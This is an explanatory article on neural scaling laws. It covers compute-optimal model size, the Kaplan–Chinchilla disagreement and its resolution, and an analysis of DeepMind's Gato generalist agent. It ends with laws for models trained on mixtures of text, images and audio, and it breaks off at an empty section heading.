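# Scaling laws for generalist AI models and the future size of models

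## Parameters, training compute and scaling laws

A generalist model is a single neural network that learns from many kinds of data or tasks, such as text, images, video games and robot movements, using one set of parameters. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predict a network's error from its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. Researchers worked them out mainly on language models, and AI developers use them to decide how large the next model should be. In 2022, the AI company DeepMind introduced a generalist agent named Gato and argued that better hardware and network designs would make it feasible to run larger agents of this kind.

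A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Training repeatedly makes small changes to these numbers to reduce the network's error. The number of parameters, $N$, is the usual measure of a model's size.

A token is one unit of a model's input or output. In a language model, it is a word or a piece of a word. A generalist model may also use tokens for image patches or robot commands. In the web text used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a word averaged about 1.4 tokens. $D$ is the number of tokens a model processes during training.

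The error here is the loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

### What a training run costs

Researchers measure computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. *Estimation*, the documentation for the research group Epoch AI's database of AI models, counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP, as chip makers usually do when reporting speed.

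A dense network uses all of its parameters on every token, and nearly all of them sit in large matrices. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of an online guide, builds up the cost from a single matrix:

- In the forward pass, when the network makes its prediction, each parameter multiplies one incoming number and the network adds the product to a running sum. That is 2 FLOP per parameter, or $2N$ per token.
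- In the backward pass, the training procedure works out how the loss would change with each parameter. This takes another matrix product of the same size, so $2N$ more.
- The procedure also needs to know how the loss would change with each number that entered the layer, because the layer before produced those numbers and needs correcting too. That is a further $2N$.

Training a model with $N$ parameters takes $6N$ FLOP per token for the forward and backward passes together, so training it on $D$ tokens takes $C = 6ND$ FLOP. Running the trained model needs only the forward pass, which takes $2N$ FLOP per token.

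The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a transformer (the standard design for language models) relates each token to the others in its input. Attention takes more compute as the input gets longer. By the guide's estimate, the ratio of attention compute to all other compute is the input length divided by eight times the network's width, so in a network 8,192 numbers wide the two become equal only at about 65,000 tokens. For shorter inputs, $6ND$ is close enough.

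A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. It has layers that contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Its total parameters are all those it stores, while its active parameters are those it uses for one token. Because only active parameters contribute to the computation, $N$ in $C = 6ND$ should be the active count, which is how Epoch AI applies the formula. A model with 1 trillion total and 50 billion active parameters takes roughly as much compute per token to train as a dense model with 50 billion parameters, but it needs enough memory for all 1 trillion.

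This also makes the phrase "tokens per parameter" ambiguous. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines one ratio for the active parameters and another for the whole body of the network, and the two differ about fourfold in its mixture-of-experts models.

### The law and the best size

The most widely used scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. This DeepMind team trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the formula

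$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because many sentences could continue in several ways. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from using a finite network, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from training it on a finite amount of data. The constants come from the fit.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later re-fitted the formula and got $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $\alpha = 0.348$, $B = 2085$ and $\beta = 0.366$. For Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the size term is 0.05 and the data term is 0.13, which gives a predicted loss of 2.00. Gopher was too big for the data it had, since a model with a quarter of the parameters and almost five times the tokens has a predicted loss of 1.97, with both terms at about 0.08.

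What is the best size for a given amount of compute? Since $D = C/6N$, every extra parameter has to be paid for in tokens, and the loss becomes a function of $N$ alone:

$$L(N) = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

The second term falls as $N$ grows and the third rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$: at the best size, one per cent more parameters would help exactly as much as one per cent more data. Solving for $N$,

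$$N_{opt} = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}} \left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

This is the compute-optimal size. The exponent on $C$ matters most for the future of model size, and it is about one half if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are about equal. In that case, the compute-optimal model for ten times the compute has about 3.2 times the parameters and trains on about 3.2 times the tokens, so the ratio of tokens to parameters stays about the same.

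### Kaplan against Chinchilla

Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, had found an exponent of 0.73 for model size. On that estimate, ten times the compute calls for more than five times the parameters but less than twice the tokens. They wrote, "Big models may be more important than big data." Developers built models accordingly, training GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion, on about 300 billion tokens each.

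Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. They then tested the result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. On MMLU, an exam-style test across 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. This is strong evidence for the result, though it is a single comparison at large scale. The scaling law also became known as "Chinchilla".

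Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to a model's parameters during training. Developers usually reduce it towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss. Kaplan's team used one long schedule for every model, so the loss measured partway through a run was higher than it would have been in a run planned to stop there. This made short training look less useful than it was.

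This turns out to be mostly wrong. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) recreated the Kaplan set-up, got an exponent of about 0.85, and then corrected one thing at a time. Counting the arithmetic in the network's last layer, which Kaplan's team had left out, lowered the exponent to 0.70. Shortening the warm-up, an initial period of small updates that took up much of the training of small models, lowered it to 0.60. Matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of the run lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the batch size and other training settings for each model size brought it to about 0.50, even without the schedule correction.

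Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the gap to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's team excluded embedding parameters, which make up the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. When Pearce and Song applied Chinchilla's law without those parameters, and only to models as small as Kaplan's, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. The two explanations overlap. Vocabulary layers are a large share of a tiny model and a negligible share of a huge one, so leaving them out changes the slope of the fitted line, and Kaplan's largest model had only 1.5 billion parameters.

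### How far to trust the fit

The Chinchilla paper also contained a mistake. DeepMind's third method, which fits the formula above, implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla itself had 20. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 usable data points from the colours and positions of dots in one of the paper's figures and fitted the formula again. The exponent rose from 0.454 to 0.513 and the best ratio fell to around 20, in line with DeepMind's other two methods. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them. The published uncertainty on the exponent was a warning sign, because it was so small that justifying it would have taken some 600,000 training runs.

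The figure of 20 has held up under other checks of the same data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper differ by up to 15.2% from those implied by the network dimensions printed beside them. They re-ran the fit with three versions of the counts, and the ratio stayed near 20 each time. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that more flexible statistical methods fit the Chinchilla data better than the formula does, but the optimal model sizes from its neural-network fit agree fairly well with the exponent of 0.513.

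Substituting that rule, $D = 20N$, into $C = 6ND$ gives $C = 120N^2$. For a budget of $10^{26}$ FLOP, the best $N$ is therefore the square root of $10^{26}/120$, or about 0.9 trillion parameters, and $D$ is about 18 trillion tokens. The re-fitted constants give nearly the same answer, 1.0 trillion parameters and 16 trillion tokens. Because of a small error in an exponent, DeepMind's constants would have given 0.42 trillion parameters, less than half as many, and 39 trillion tokens.

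That sensitivity calls for caution at $10^{26}$ FLOP, which is about 170 times the compute of Chinchilla. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other constants that fit the same runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in each set, the fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

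The form of the standard law is also open to question. It assumes that adding parameters lowers the loss by the same amount however much data there is. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, showed that increasing parameters and data together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains, and that the standard law is off by several per cent for models with very many or very few tokens per parameter. They corrected it by raising the sum of the size and data terms to a further fitted power. In the hardest test on their own training runs, predicting models larger and longer-trained than any in the fit, this cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7%, although the gain in that test was slight on a second dataset. At the compute of today's largest models, the optimal number of tokens per parameter can differ a hundredfold between the two laws, and the ratios measured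 so far follow the new law more closely.

The exponent of about one half is well supported for text models within the range of the experiments, and 20 tokens per parameter is a decent default in that range. A specific parameter count at $10^{26}$ FLOP is a rough guess. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curve in their data, which suggests that the best size for large budgets may be smaller than this exponent implies.

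### Best, cheapest and feasible size

Arguments about how large models "should" be often run together three sizes that can be far apart.

The compute-optimal size gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. It ignores everything that happens after training.

A model also uses $2N$ FLOP for every token it processes once people are using it, so the size that minimizes total compute over its life is smaller than the size that minimizes training compute alone. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* that a developer who expects around a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer than the Chinchilla rule advises. Developers have gone far in this direction. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, for example, had about 1,900 training tokens per parameter, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

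On paper, making a model smaller than ideal for its training compute raises its loss only slightly. With the re-fitted constants and $10^{26}$ FLOP, a model of 0.3 trillion parameters has a predicted loss only 0.006 above that of the best model, which is more than three times as large and as expensive to run. A model of the ideal size could have matched the smaller model's loss with about 60% of the training compute. The increase in loss is probably somewhat bigger at extreme ratios of tokens to parameters, since Sardana and colleagues found that laws fitted at ordinary ratios overestimate the benefit of extra tokens there.

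The feasible size is the largest model that can run at the required speed within a given memory and cost. It depends on how many parameters fit in a chip's memory, how quickly the chip can read them, and how long the user or robot can wait for an answer, but not on any term in the loss formula. In a mixture of experts, total and active parameters affect the feasible size differently. Most of the running cost comes from active parameters and from the memory the model keeps of the text so far, according to a LessWrong discussion titled *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, so a developer can keep adding total parameters until they start to slow the model down. DeepMind's 2022 claim was about feasible size, which a better chip can raise without changing the compute-optimal size if the training budget stays the same.

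## Gato: one network for 604 tasks and its case for larger models

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced Gato, makes the claim about feasible size. Gato is a transformer that uses the same 1.18 billion parameters to play Atari video games, caption images, hold a rudimentary conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Researchers already had separate networks for each of these tasks. Gato handles them all with one network, mostly by putting the data into a common format.

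### One format for words, pictures and torques

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, so Gato's inputs and outputs all have to take that form:

- **Text.** A standard program splits text into word pieces, each with a number from 0 to 31,999.
- **Images.** Gato cuts each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and reads them row by row. A small network turns each square directly into a list of numbers, so image tokens have no place in the vocabulary.
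- **Button presses.** These are already whole numbers, and they keep their values, from 0 to 1,023. The same number can therefore stand for a word piece or a button, and Gato has to tell which from the context.
- **Joint torques and other continuous values.** Gato divides the range from −1 to 1 into 1,024 equal bins and numbers them from 32,000 upwards. A torque of 0.5 falls in bin 768 and becomes token 32,768.

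Sensor readings can lie far outside that range, so Gato first compresses them with

$$F(x) = \mathrm{sgn}(x)\,\frac{\log(\mu|x|+1)}{\log(M\mu+1)}, \qquad \mu = 100,\ M = 256$$

The logarithm keeps fine distinctions between small readings but blurs those between large ones. Actions already lie between −1 and 1, so they skip this step.

The tokens are then arranged by time step in chronological order, with each step made up of the agent's observation, a separator and its action, in that order. An Atari frame takes up 20 image tokens, plus the separator and action, so Gato's window of 1,024 tokens holds fewer than 50 frames of play.

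### How Gato learns and acts

Gato learns by imitation. Most of its control data came from specialist agents that other training runs had produced, one task or group of tasks at a time, by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward). Gato never receives a reward itself. It learns to predict what the specialist did next, using the same kind of loss as a language model, with one change:

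$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{l} m_l \,\log p_\theta(s_l \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{l-1})$$

Here $s_l$ is the token at position $l$, and the mask $m_l$ is 1 if that token is text or part of an action and 0 otherwise. Gato takes images and sensor values as input but is not trained to predict them. Only about one token in 22 counts towards the loss in an Atari sequence, compared with every token in ordinary text.

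Many of Gato's tasks look alike at first glance. To identify the task, Reed and colleagues began a quarter of the training sequences with a prompt taken from another episode of the same task.

DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* (2022), a short web summary of the paper, describes how Gato acts. Gato reads a prompt, such as a demonstration, followed by the first observation. It then samples the action one token at a time, adding each token to the sequence before sampling the next, so an action made of several numbers takes several passes through the network. The game or simulator carries out the completed action and returns a new observation, and the process repeats.

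The 604 tasks consist of 596 control tasks and eight collections of text or captioned images. Control data made up 85% of what Gato processed in training. Gato scored at least 50% on over 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where 0% is the score of an agent acting at random and 100% is the score of the expert that supplied the data.

Sourbut (2022), in *Gato's generalisation*, considered Gato no more general than the collection of experts it had copied. He thought it might be better described as a way of compressing many trained agents into one network. To judge it that way, he thought, readers would need to compare it with the original agents, but the Gato paper didn't give their parameter counts or the compute needed to run them.

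### The argument for larger agents

Some language models of the time had hundreds of billions of parameters. Reed and colleagues kept Gato near 1.2 billion so that it could control a real robot in real time. As hardware and architectures improved, they expected the feasible size to rise, "pushing generalist models higher up the scaling law curve." Their argument has three premises:

1. Real-time robot control limits an agent like Gato to about 1.2 billion parameters.
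2. Larger agents of this kind perform better.
3. Better hardware and architectures will raise the limit.

### The robot's deadline

The robot arm experiments give direct evidence for the limit. The arm needs 20 commands a second, so Gato has 0.05 seconds to produce each one. It ran on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a graphics card sold mainly for gaming computers. To get close to the deadline, the team shortened Gato's context on the robot to a single time step and changed the training so that Gato could produce all the tokens of a robot action in one pass. It still missed the deadline by about 0.01 seconds.

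Gato's feasible size of 1.2 billion parameters depended on using one graphics card, a particular command rate and almost no memory of what had just happened. A slower robot arm or a bigger computer would have changed the feasible size.

The limit on Gato's size came from one task of the 604, stacking on the real robot, which supplied about 1.3% of the training data. An Atari emulator can pause until the model chooses its next move, and captioning an image has no deadline. Without the robot, DeepMind could have trained a much larger Gato in 2022.

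Training cost did not limit Gato's size. In a LessWrong discussion also titled *A Generalist Agent* (2022), the researcher Lennart Heim estimated that Gato cost about $49,000 to train, based on 256 of Google's TPU v3 chips running for four days at $2 an hour each. He estimated that PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, cost more than $11 million. He calculated that with PaLM's budget and the Chinchilla rule, Gato could have been 106 times larger, with about 125 billion parameters.

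### Three sizes

To test whether size helps, Reed and colleagues trained versions of Gato with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. They scored each version as a percentage of expert performance, averaged the scores within each domain (such as Atari or a family of simulated robots), and then averaged across domains. Larger models always did better than smaller ones trained on the same number of tokens. Each step up in size raised the average score by roughly a fifth, judging by eye from the paper's chart.

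The larger models also generally needed fewer demonstrations to adapt. Reed and colleagues fine-tuned all three models, training them further on a small number of demonstrations of simulated block stacking with unfamiliar shapes. The 79-million-parameter model was clearly the worst. The 364-million-parameter model got worse when it had only one demonstration, because it overfitted.

This is decent evidence that size helped between 79 million and 1.18 billion parameters. It is much weaker evidence for a scaling law, although the paper calls this part "Scaling Laws Analysis". A power law with a constant term has three adjustable numbers, so it can fit almost any three points that rise and level off, and there was no fourth point to check the prediction. By comparison, Hoffmann and colleagues had more than 400 runs.

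The models in the comparison also trained on the same number of tokens, so the largest used about 15 times as much training compute as the smallest. The size study therefore doesn't show whether the smallest model would have caught up if it had trained 15 times longer, which anyone deciding how to allocate a budget needs to know.

Reed and colleagues measured performance by an average score, which depends on how the tasks are grouped. Sokoban, a single puzzle game, counts as much as all 254 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D worlds. A score can also stall when a model already copies its expert well, or jump when a small improvement in prediction lets the model finish a level.

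The Gato team did not use the loss because they found it a poor guide to the rewards Gato earned. In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) think such findings come from training repeatedly on a limited dataset. They re-analysed an earlier study of agents in Atari and the dungeon game NetHack, which repeated no data, and found that reward rose consistently as loss fell, with correlations stronger than −0.94 in every game. Gato, by contrast, trained on some of its data dozens of times.

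### The Atari comparison

Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games. Reed and colleagues also trained a network of the same size on Atari alone, and it beat the average human on 44 of 51 games. On the other seven, the experts that supplied the training data also scored below the human average.

The paper takes this gap as a sign that a larger Gato would do better. Sourbut listed this inference among the paper's examples of motivated reasoning. Both networks had 1.18 billion parameters, so their size cannot explain the gap. Perhaps Gato's other tasks took up capacity that Atari needed, in which case a larger network should help. But the specialist also trained only on Atari, while the 51 standard games made up less than a tenth of Gato's training. If that contributed to the gap, more Atari training would have closed some of it without extra parameters.

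Results from outside DeepMind make it seem less likely that Gato simply had too few parameters. Sourbut pointed out that DQN, DeepMind's Atari-playing system from the previous decade, used a separate network of little more than a million parameters for each game. Fifty-one such networks would have less than a tenth of Gato's parameters in total. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained one network with 200 million parameters on 41 Atari games. It averaged 126% of human performance, excluding the best and worst quarters of the results. By the $6ND$ rule, its batch size and step count imply about $3.8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, almost exactly Gato's training compute. Lee's team had far more Atari data and a better way of picking out expert moves, so the two systems differ in more than size. Still, a network one-sixth as large as Gato did well with about the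 same compute when all of it was used for Atari.

Lee and colleagues' results do support the premise that size helps. They also trained versions with 10 million and 40 million parameters, and scores rose with size. Like Reed's team, they tested only three sizes, and they trained each once. Networks that specialised in a single game still did best.

### What carried over between tasks

The case for one large network would be stronger if learning some tasks helped with others. To test this, Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of the training data and fine-tuned on each. They compared networks that had first trained on all the remaining data, only on data from the same domain, only on text and images, or on nothing. They used the 364-million-parameter model to save compute.

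| Held-out task | Effect of earlier training |
|---|---|
| Cartpole (swinging up and balancing a pole) | Training on everything worked best, then the same domain; text and images alone gave no benefit |
| Assembly (a simulated robot arm) | Training on everything was slightly better than the same domain; text and images alone did harm |
| Collecting apples in DeepMind Lab | The same domain was already enough to get near the maximum; text and images alone helped somewhat |
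| Boxing (Atari) | No benefit; the network that started from nothing seemed to do best |

The apple result makes sense because the simulated rooms look a little like photographs, whereas neither cartpole nor assembly used images. Reed and colleagues guessed that Boxing looks too different from everything else in the data.

On the real robot, Gato's earlier training helped when the new task was similar to an old one. Gato had already learned to stack red blocks on blue ones. After fine-tuning to stack blue on green, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained only on the new demonstrations.

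Sourbut concluded that closely related training speeds up learning, while unrelated training has no effect or hinders it. That fits most of the table, though the gain on cartpole from adding other domains is slight evidence for variety. The comparisons cover only four tasks, and because they all used one model size, they cannot show whether transfer improves as models grow, which matters most for the argument.

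### What faster hardware would buy

Reed and colleagues predicted that the feasible model size would rise, but did not estimate how fast. The rise was very likely, and robot models did later pass 1.2 billion parameters. But Gato had run with almost no memory of recent events in order to meet the deadline, so a robotics team might sensibly use the first gain in chip speed to restore that memory or send commands more often, rather than run a larger model.

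Commenters in the LessWrong discussion suggested changing the architecture as another way around the limit, by using a mixture of experts or running different parts of a network at different speeds. A large, slow part could then interpret the scene while a small, fast part moved the arm.

Interconnects' *Scaling laws for robotics & RL*, a newsletter article from early 2023, identified Gato's core limitation as its need for experts to prepare data in every environment. Developers can get more text for a language model from the web, but to train an agent like Gato on a new game, they must first build or hire a competent player.

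### How large should Gato have been?

Gato trained for 1 million steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so it processed about $5.2 \times 10^{11}$ tokens. Its training compute was therefore

$$C = 6ND = 6 \times (1.18 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.2 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.7 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes a second method, which calculates compute from the chips used and the running time. At their peak speed of 123 trillion FLOP per second, 256 TPU v3 chips could do $1.1 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP in four days. The first estimate is about a third of that, and running at a third of peak speed is plausible for a large training run.

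For Gato's compute, the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives $N = \sqrt{C/120}$, or about 5.6 billion parameters trained on 110 billion tokens. Gato had 444 tokens per parameter. If it had been a text model, the re-fitted Chinchilla formula would predict a loss about 0.06 above the lowest possible for its compute, and a model of the ideal size could have matched it with about 45% of the compute. By that standard Gato was too small, which is expected because its size was chosen to let it control a robot in real time.

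The text rule may well not apply to Gato, because 1,000 tokens of Atari give it far less to learn from than 1,000 tokens of text give a language model. Most of the Atari tokens encode images, which Gato is not trained to predict. The $6ND$ formula counts the same compute for both.

Gato's data was also very uneven. The 51 standard Atari games supplied 1.26 billion tokens but made up 9.5% of the training mix, so training repeated them about 40 times. It covered only about 2% of the largest control dataset, which had 791 billion tokens. Pearce and colleagues argue that measuring scaling cleanly requires enough data to avoid repetition and enough variety for larger models to keep learning. They note that many datasets are unsuitable because a fixed, already trained agent generated the behaviour. Much of Gato's data lacks either the quantity or the variety they call for.

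Their own measurements suggest a different rule for agents of this type. They trained transformers to imitate people playing the video game *Bleeding Edge*, splitting each frame into 540 tokens and counting only the actions in the loss. They liken this design to Gato's, though Gato does not convert its image patches into discrete tokens. The best model size grew with compute $C$ as $C^{0.32}$, compared with roughly $C^{0.5}$ for text. At that rate, ten times the compute is best used with about 2.1 times the parameters and 4.8 times the tokens. When they fed in each frame as a single vector and predicted the parts of each action together, the same fitting method gave an exponent of 0.47, close to that for text. The best model size can apparently depend on how an agent takes in images and produces actions.

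An exponent describes how quickly the best size grows but not its starting value, so these results can't be turned into a parameter count for Gato. The 0.32 exponent is also uncertain, because the small models were still improving when training stopped and Pearce's team had to rely on a fitted formula.

Gwern Branwen, a writer who was generally enthusiastic about scaling, noted at the time that DeepMind's team "certainly didn't derive scaling laws on the overall task mix," and he wondered whether Gato had finished learning any of its tasks. To find the best size, DeepMind would have had to train many models on Gato's own mixture of data, varying the number of parameters and the number of training tokens separately.

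## How a scaling law changes when one model learns several kinds of data

Nobody measured the best size for Gato's mixture of text, images and control data. Several teams have since fitted scaling laws to families of models trained on mixtures of text, images and sound. Most of these laws keep the shape of the Chinchilla formula and add terms for how different kinds of data affect one another.

### Separate models follow separate laws

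Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, tested whether power laws hold outside language. The team, at OpenAI, trained transformers on images, video, captioned images and mathematics problems. In every domain, the loss fell with model size along the same type of curve:

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

$L_\infty$ is the floor, like $E$ in the Chinchilla formula, and $N_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants of the domain. The constants varied a lot:

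| Data | Floor $L_\infty$ | Exponent $\alpha$ | Cut in the loss above the floor from ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 1.01 | 0.24 | 42% |
| Mathematics (harder problems than in training) | 0.28 | 0.16 | 31% |
| Images, 32 by 32 pixels | 2.20 | 0.13 | 26% |
| Language (from earlier work) | none found | 0.07 | 15% |

The best model size grew with compute at a similar rate in every domain, with exponents from 0.64 to 0.75. This work shares several authors with Kaplan's study of text, which found an exponent of 0.73, and it was published more than a year before Chinchilla. The exponents are therefore probably too high, and the similarity between domains needs to be checked with later methods.

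Each network behind these curves could use all its parameters and training tokens for a single type of data, except the captioned-image models, which learned two types in a fixed proportion. The curves therefore don't describe one model that learns all the domains. Each domain also has its own best model size, but a generalist model can have only one size, so someone has to decide how much each domain matters. Comparing losses can't settle this, because predicting a patch of an image and predicting a piece of a word are different problems with different minimum losses. Bu and colleagues, for example, trained joint models to reduce the text loss plus three times the image loss, and a different weighting could give a different best size.

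A law for a joint model also has to account for four effects:

- **Shared capacity.** The same parameters have to serve every domain, so each domain may in effect get a smaller network.
- **Transfer.** Training on one domain may help with another, as Gato's other tasks helped it learn to balance a pole.
- **Interference.** Training on one domain may make the model worse at another.
- **Repetition.** Some domains have little data, so a large model sees the same examples many times, and each pass teaches it less.

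### Two kinds of data in equal shares

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, put the first three effects into a formula. This team, mostly at Meta, ran over 250 experiments on seven kinds of data: text, code, images, captioned images, speech, transcribed speech and molecules written as strings of symbols. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to each kind alone, then trained models on seven different pairs, taking half the tokens from each member of the pair. For kinds $i$ and $j$, the joint law is

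$$L(N,D_i,D_j) = \frac{L(N,D_i)+L(N,D_j)}{2} - C_{ij} + \frac{A_{ij}}{N^{\alpha_{ij}}} + \frac{B_{ij}}{(D_i+D_j)^{\beta_{ij}}}$$

The fraction at the start is the average loss of two separate models, each with $N$ parameters and its own data. $C_{ij}$ is the most that the two kinds of data can help each other. The last two terms are the cost of learning both with a finite network and finite data. Joint training helps when

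$$C_{ij} > \frac{A_{ij}}{N^{\alpha_{ij}}} + \frac{B_{ij}}{(D_i+D_j)^{\beta_{ij}}}$$

and harms when the right-hand side is larger. Aghajanyan and colleagues call the point where the two sides are equal the competition barrier.

The comparison is demanding for the joint model, which has $N$ parameters while the two separate models have $2N$ between them, for the same training compute. A joint model exactly at the barrier matches the pair with half the storage, so a developer might reasonably prefer one that falls somewhat short of it.

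For speech and text, the fitted law predicted that crossing the barrier with the least compute would take a model of 28 billion parameters trained on 45 billion tokens. The team then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, and it crossed the barrier. This is good evidence that size can turn interference into a net gain, because the prediction was made before the test and concerned a model more than four times larger than any in the fit. But the test covered only one of the seven pairs. The formula also makes a crossing inevitable for any pair with a positive $C_{ij}$, because this benefit stays constant while the interference terms shrink towards zero as the model and its data grow. The formula could not represent a benefit that also faded with scale.

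The training curves give some independent evidence that small networks lack the capacity to learn two things at once. In one run of a 2.7-billion-parameter model, the speech loss stopped improving for about 15,000 steps. Such pauses were rarer in larger models.

### Three kinds of data in unequal shares

Developers rarely mix data half and half. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, fitted a law for text, images and audio in any proportion. They trained mixture-of-experts models in six sizes, from 457 million to 8.3 billion total parameters (259 million to 2.6 billion active), in 268 runs. At each size, the grid contained:

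- text alone, from 10 to 100 billion tokens, and images or audio alone, from 5 to 25 billion;
- 100 billion tokens of text mixed with images or with audio, 5 to 25 billion of them non-text, and equal mixtures of 25 billion each;
- the same 100-billion-token mixtures with only 5 billion unique image or audio tokens, repeated up to five times;
- images and audio together, 25 billion tokens each;
- all three kinds, with 100 billion text tokens and another 50 billion split between images and audio in five ways.

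The law gives a separate loss for each kind of data $m$:

$$L_m = E_m + \frac{A_m}{\left[N e^{c_m(1-h_m)}\right]^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{B_m}{\left[U_m\,\varphi_m(r_m)\, e^{\sum_{k\neq m} v_{k\to m}h_k}\right]^{\beta_m}}$$

It is the Chinchilla formula with an effective parameter count and an effective token count in the square brackets. $N$ here is the total parameter count, and $h_m$ is the share of training tokens that belong to kind $m$. A negative $c_m$ means that the network in effect shrinks for kind $m$ as other data takes up more of the mixture. $v_{k\to m}$ is the effect of kind $k$ on kind $m$, positive for transfer and negative for interference. $U_m$ is the number of unique tokens, and $\varphi_m(r_m)$ says how many passes over fresh data $r_m$ passes over the same data are worth:

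$$\varphi_m(r) = 1 + R_m\left(1-e^{-(r-1)/R_m}\right)$$

However often the data repeats, it is never worth more than $1+R_m$ fresh passes. The main fitted values were:

| | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity coefficient $c_m$ | −0.46 | −0.85 | −1.87 |
| Effective parameters at a 10% share of the mixture | 66% | 47% | 19% |
| Effect of text on it | – | −0.58 | −0.10 |
| Effect of images on it | −0.56 | – | −0.80 |
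| Effect of audio on it | +0.15 | +0.13 | – |
| Repetition limit $R_m$ | – | 1.00 | 1.76 |

Suppose a developer adds 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens. Images are then 9% of the mixture, and the effective amount of text falls by a factor of $e^{-0.56\times0.09}$, or 0.95. This is a small loss, equivalent to removing about 50 billion text tokens. The loss is much larger for audio at a 10% share. The whole network would have to be about five times larger to give audio as many effective parameters as it would have in an audio-only model. On these numbers, the minor domains in a mixture gain the most from a bigger model.

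Khandelwal and colleagues tested the law's predictions on three training runs that weren't used to fit it. In one, they trained a model with 12.6 billion total parameters from scratch on 200 billion tokens, mostly text. The predictions were off by 2.5% for text, 2.1% for audio and 0.1% for images. In the other two, they continued training an existing text model on new mixtures. Five of the six predictions for these runs were within 1.7%, but the predicted text loss after a switch to a mixture with only 20% text was 6.7% too low.

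These percentages make the law look more accurate than it is, because most of each loss is the floor $E_m$. In the 12.6-billion-parameter run, the text loss was 2.43 and the fitted floor was 1.91. The error of 0.06 is about 12% of the remaining 0.52, which is the part that training can affect.

Capacity sharing and repetition are clearly real effects in these models, but the individual transfer coefficients are rough estimates. When the team refitted the law without capacity sharing, its average error rose by 38%, and without repetition it rose by 49%. Removing the transfer terms did not raise the average error, although the worst error rose from 2.2% to 2.6%. The estimated effect of images on text ranged from −0.04 to −0.58 depending on how many of the model sizes the team used, and the two positive effects of audio could easily be zero.

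Text apparently helps a model understand images but interferes with generating them. When Khandelwal and colleagues fitted the two tasks separately, the effect of text was +0.40 on understanding and −0.72 on generation. A generalist like Gato, which takes in images but never has to predict them, might avoid much of this interference.

A mixture of experts might solve the problem by sending each kind of data to its own experts, but it doesn't always do this. In Khandelwal's models, text, images and audio used the same experts in nearly the same proportions. But Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, found that some of their experts specialised in text or images, especially in the first and last layers. The two teams used different numbers of experts and different data, so a developer can't count on specialisation happening by itself.

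### Matched and unmatched data

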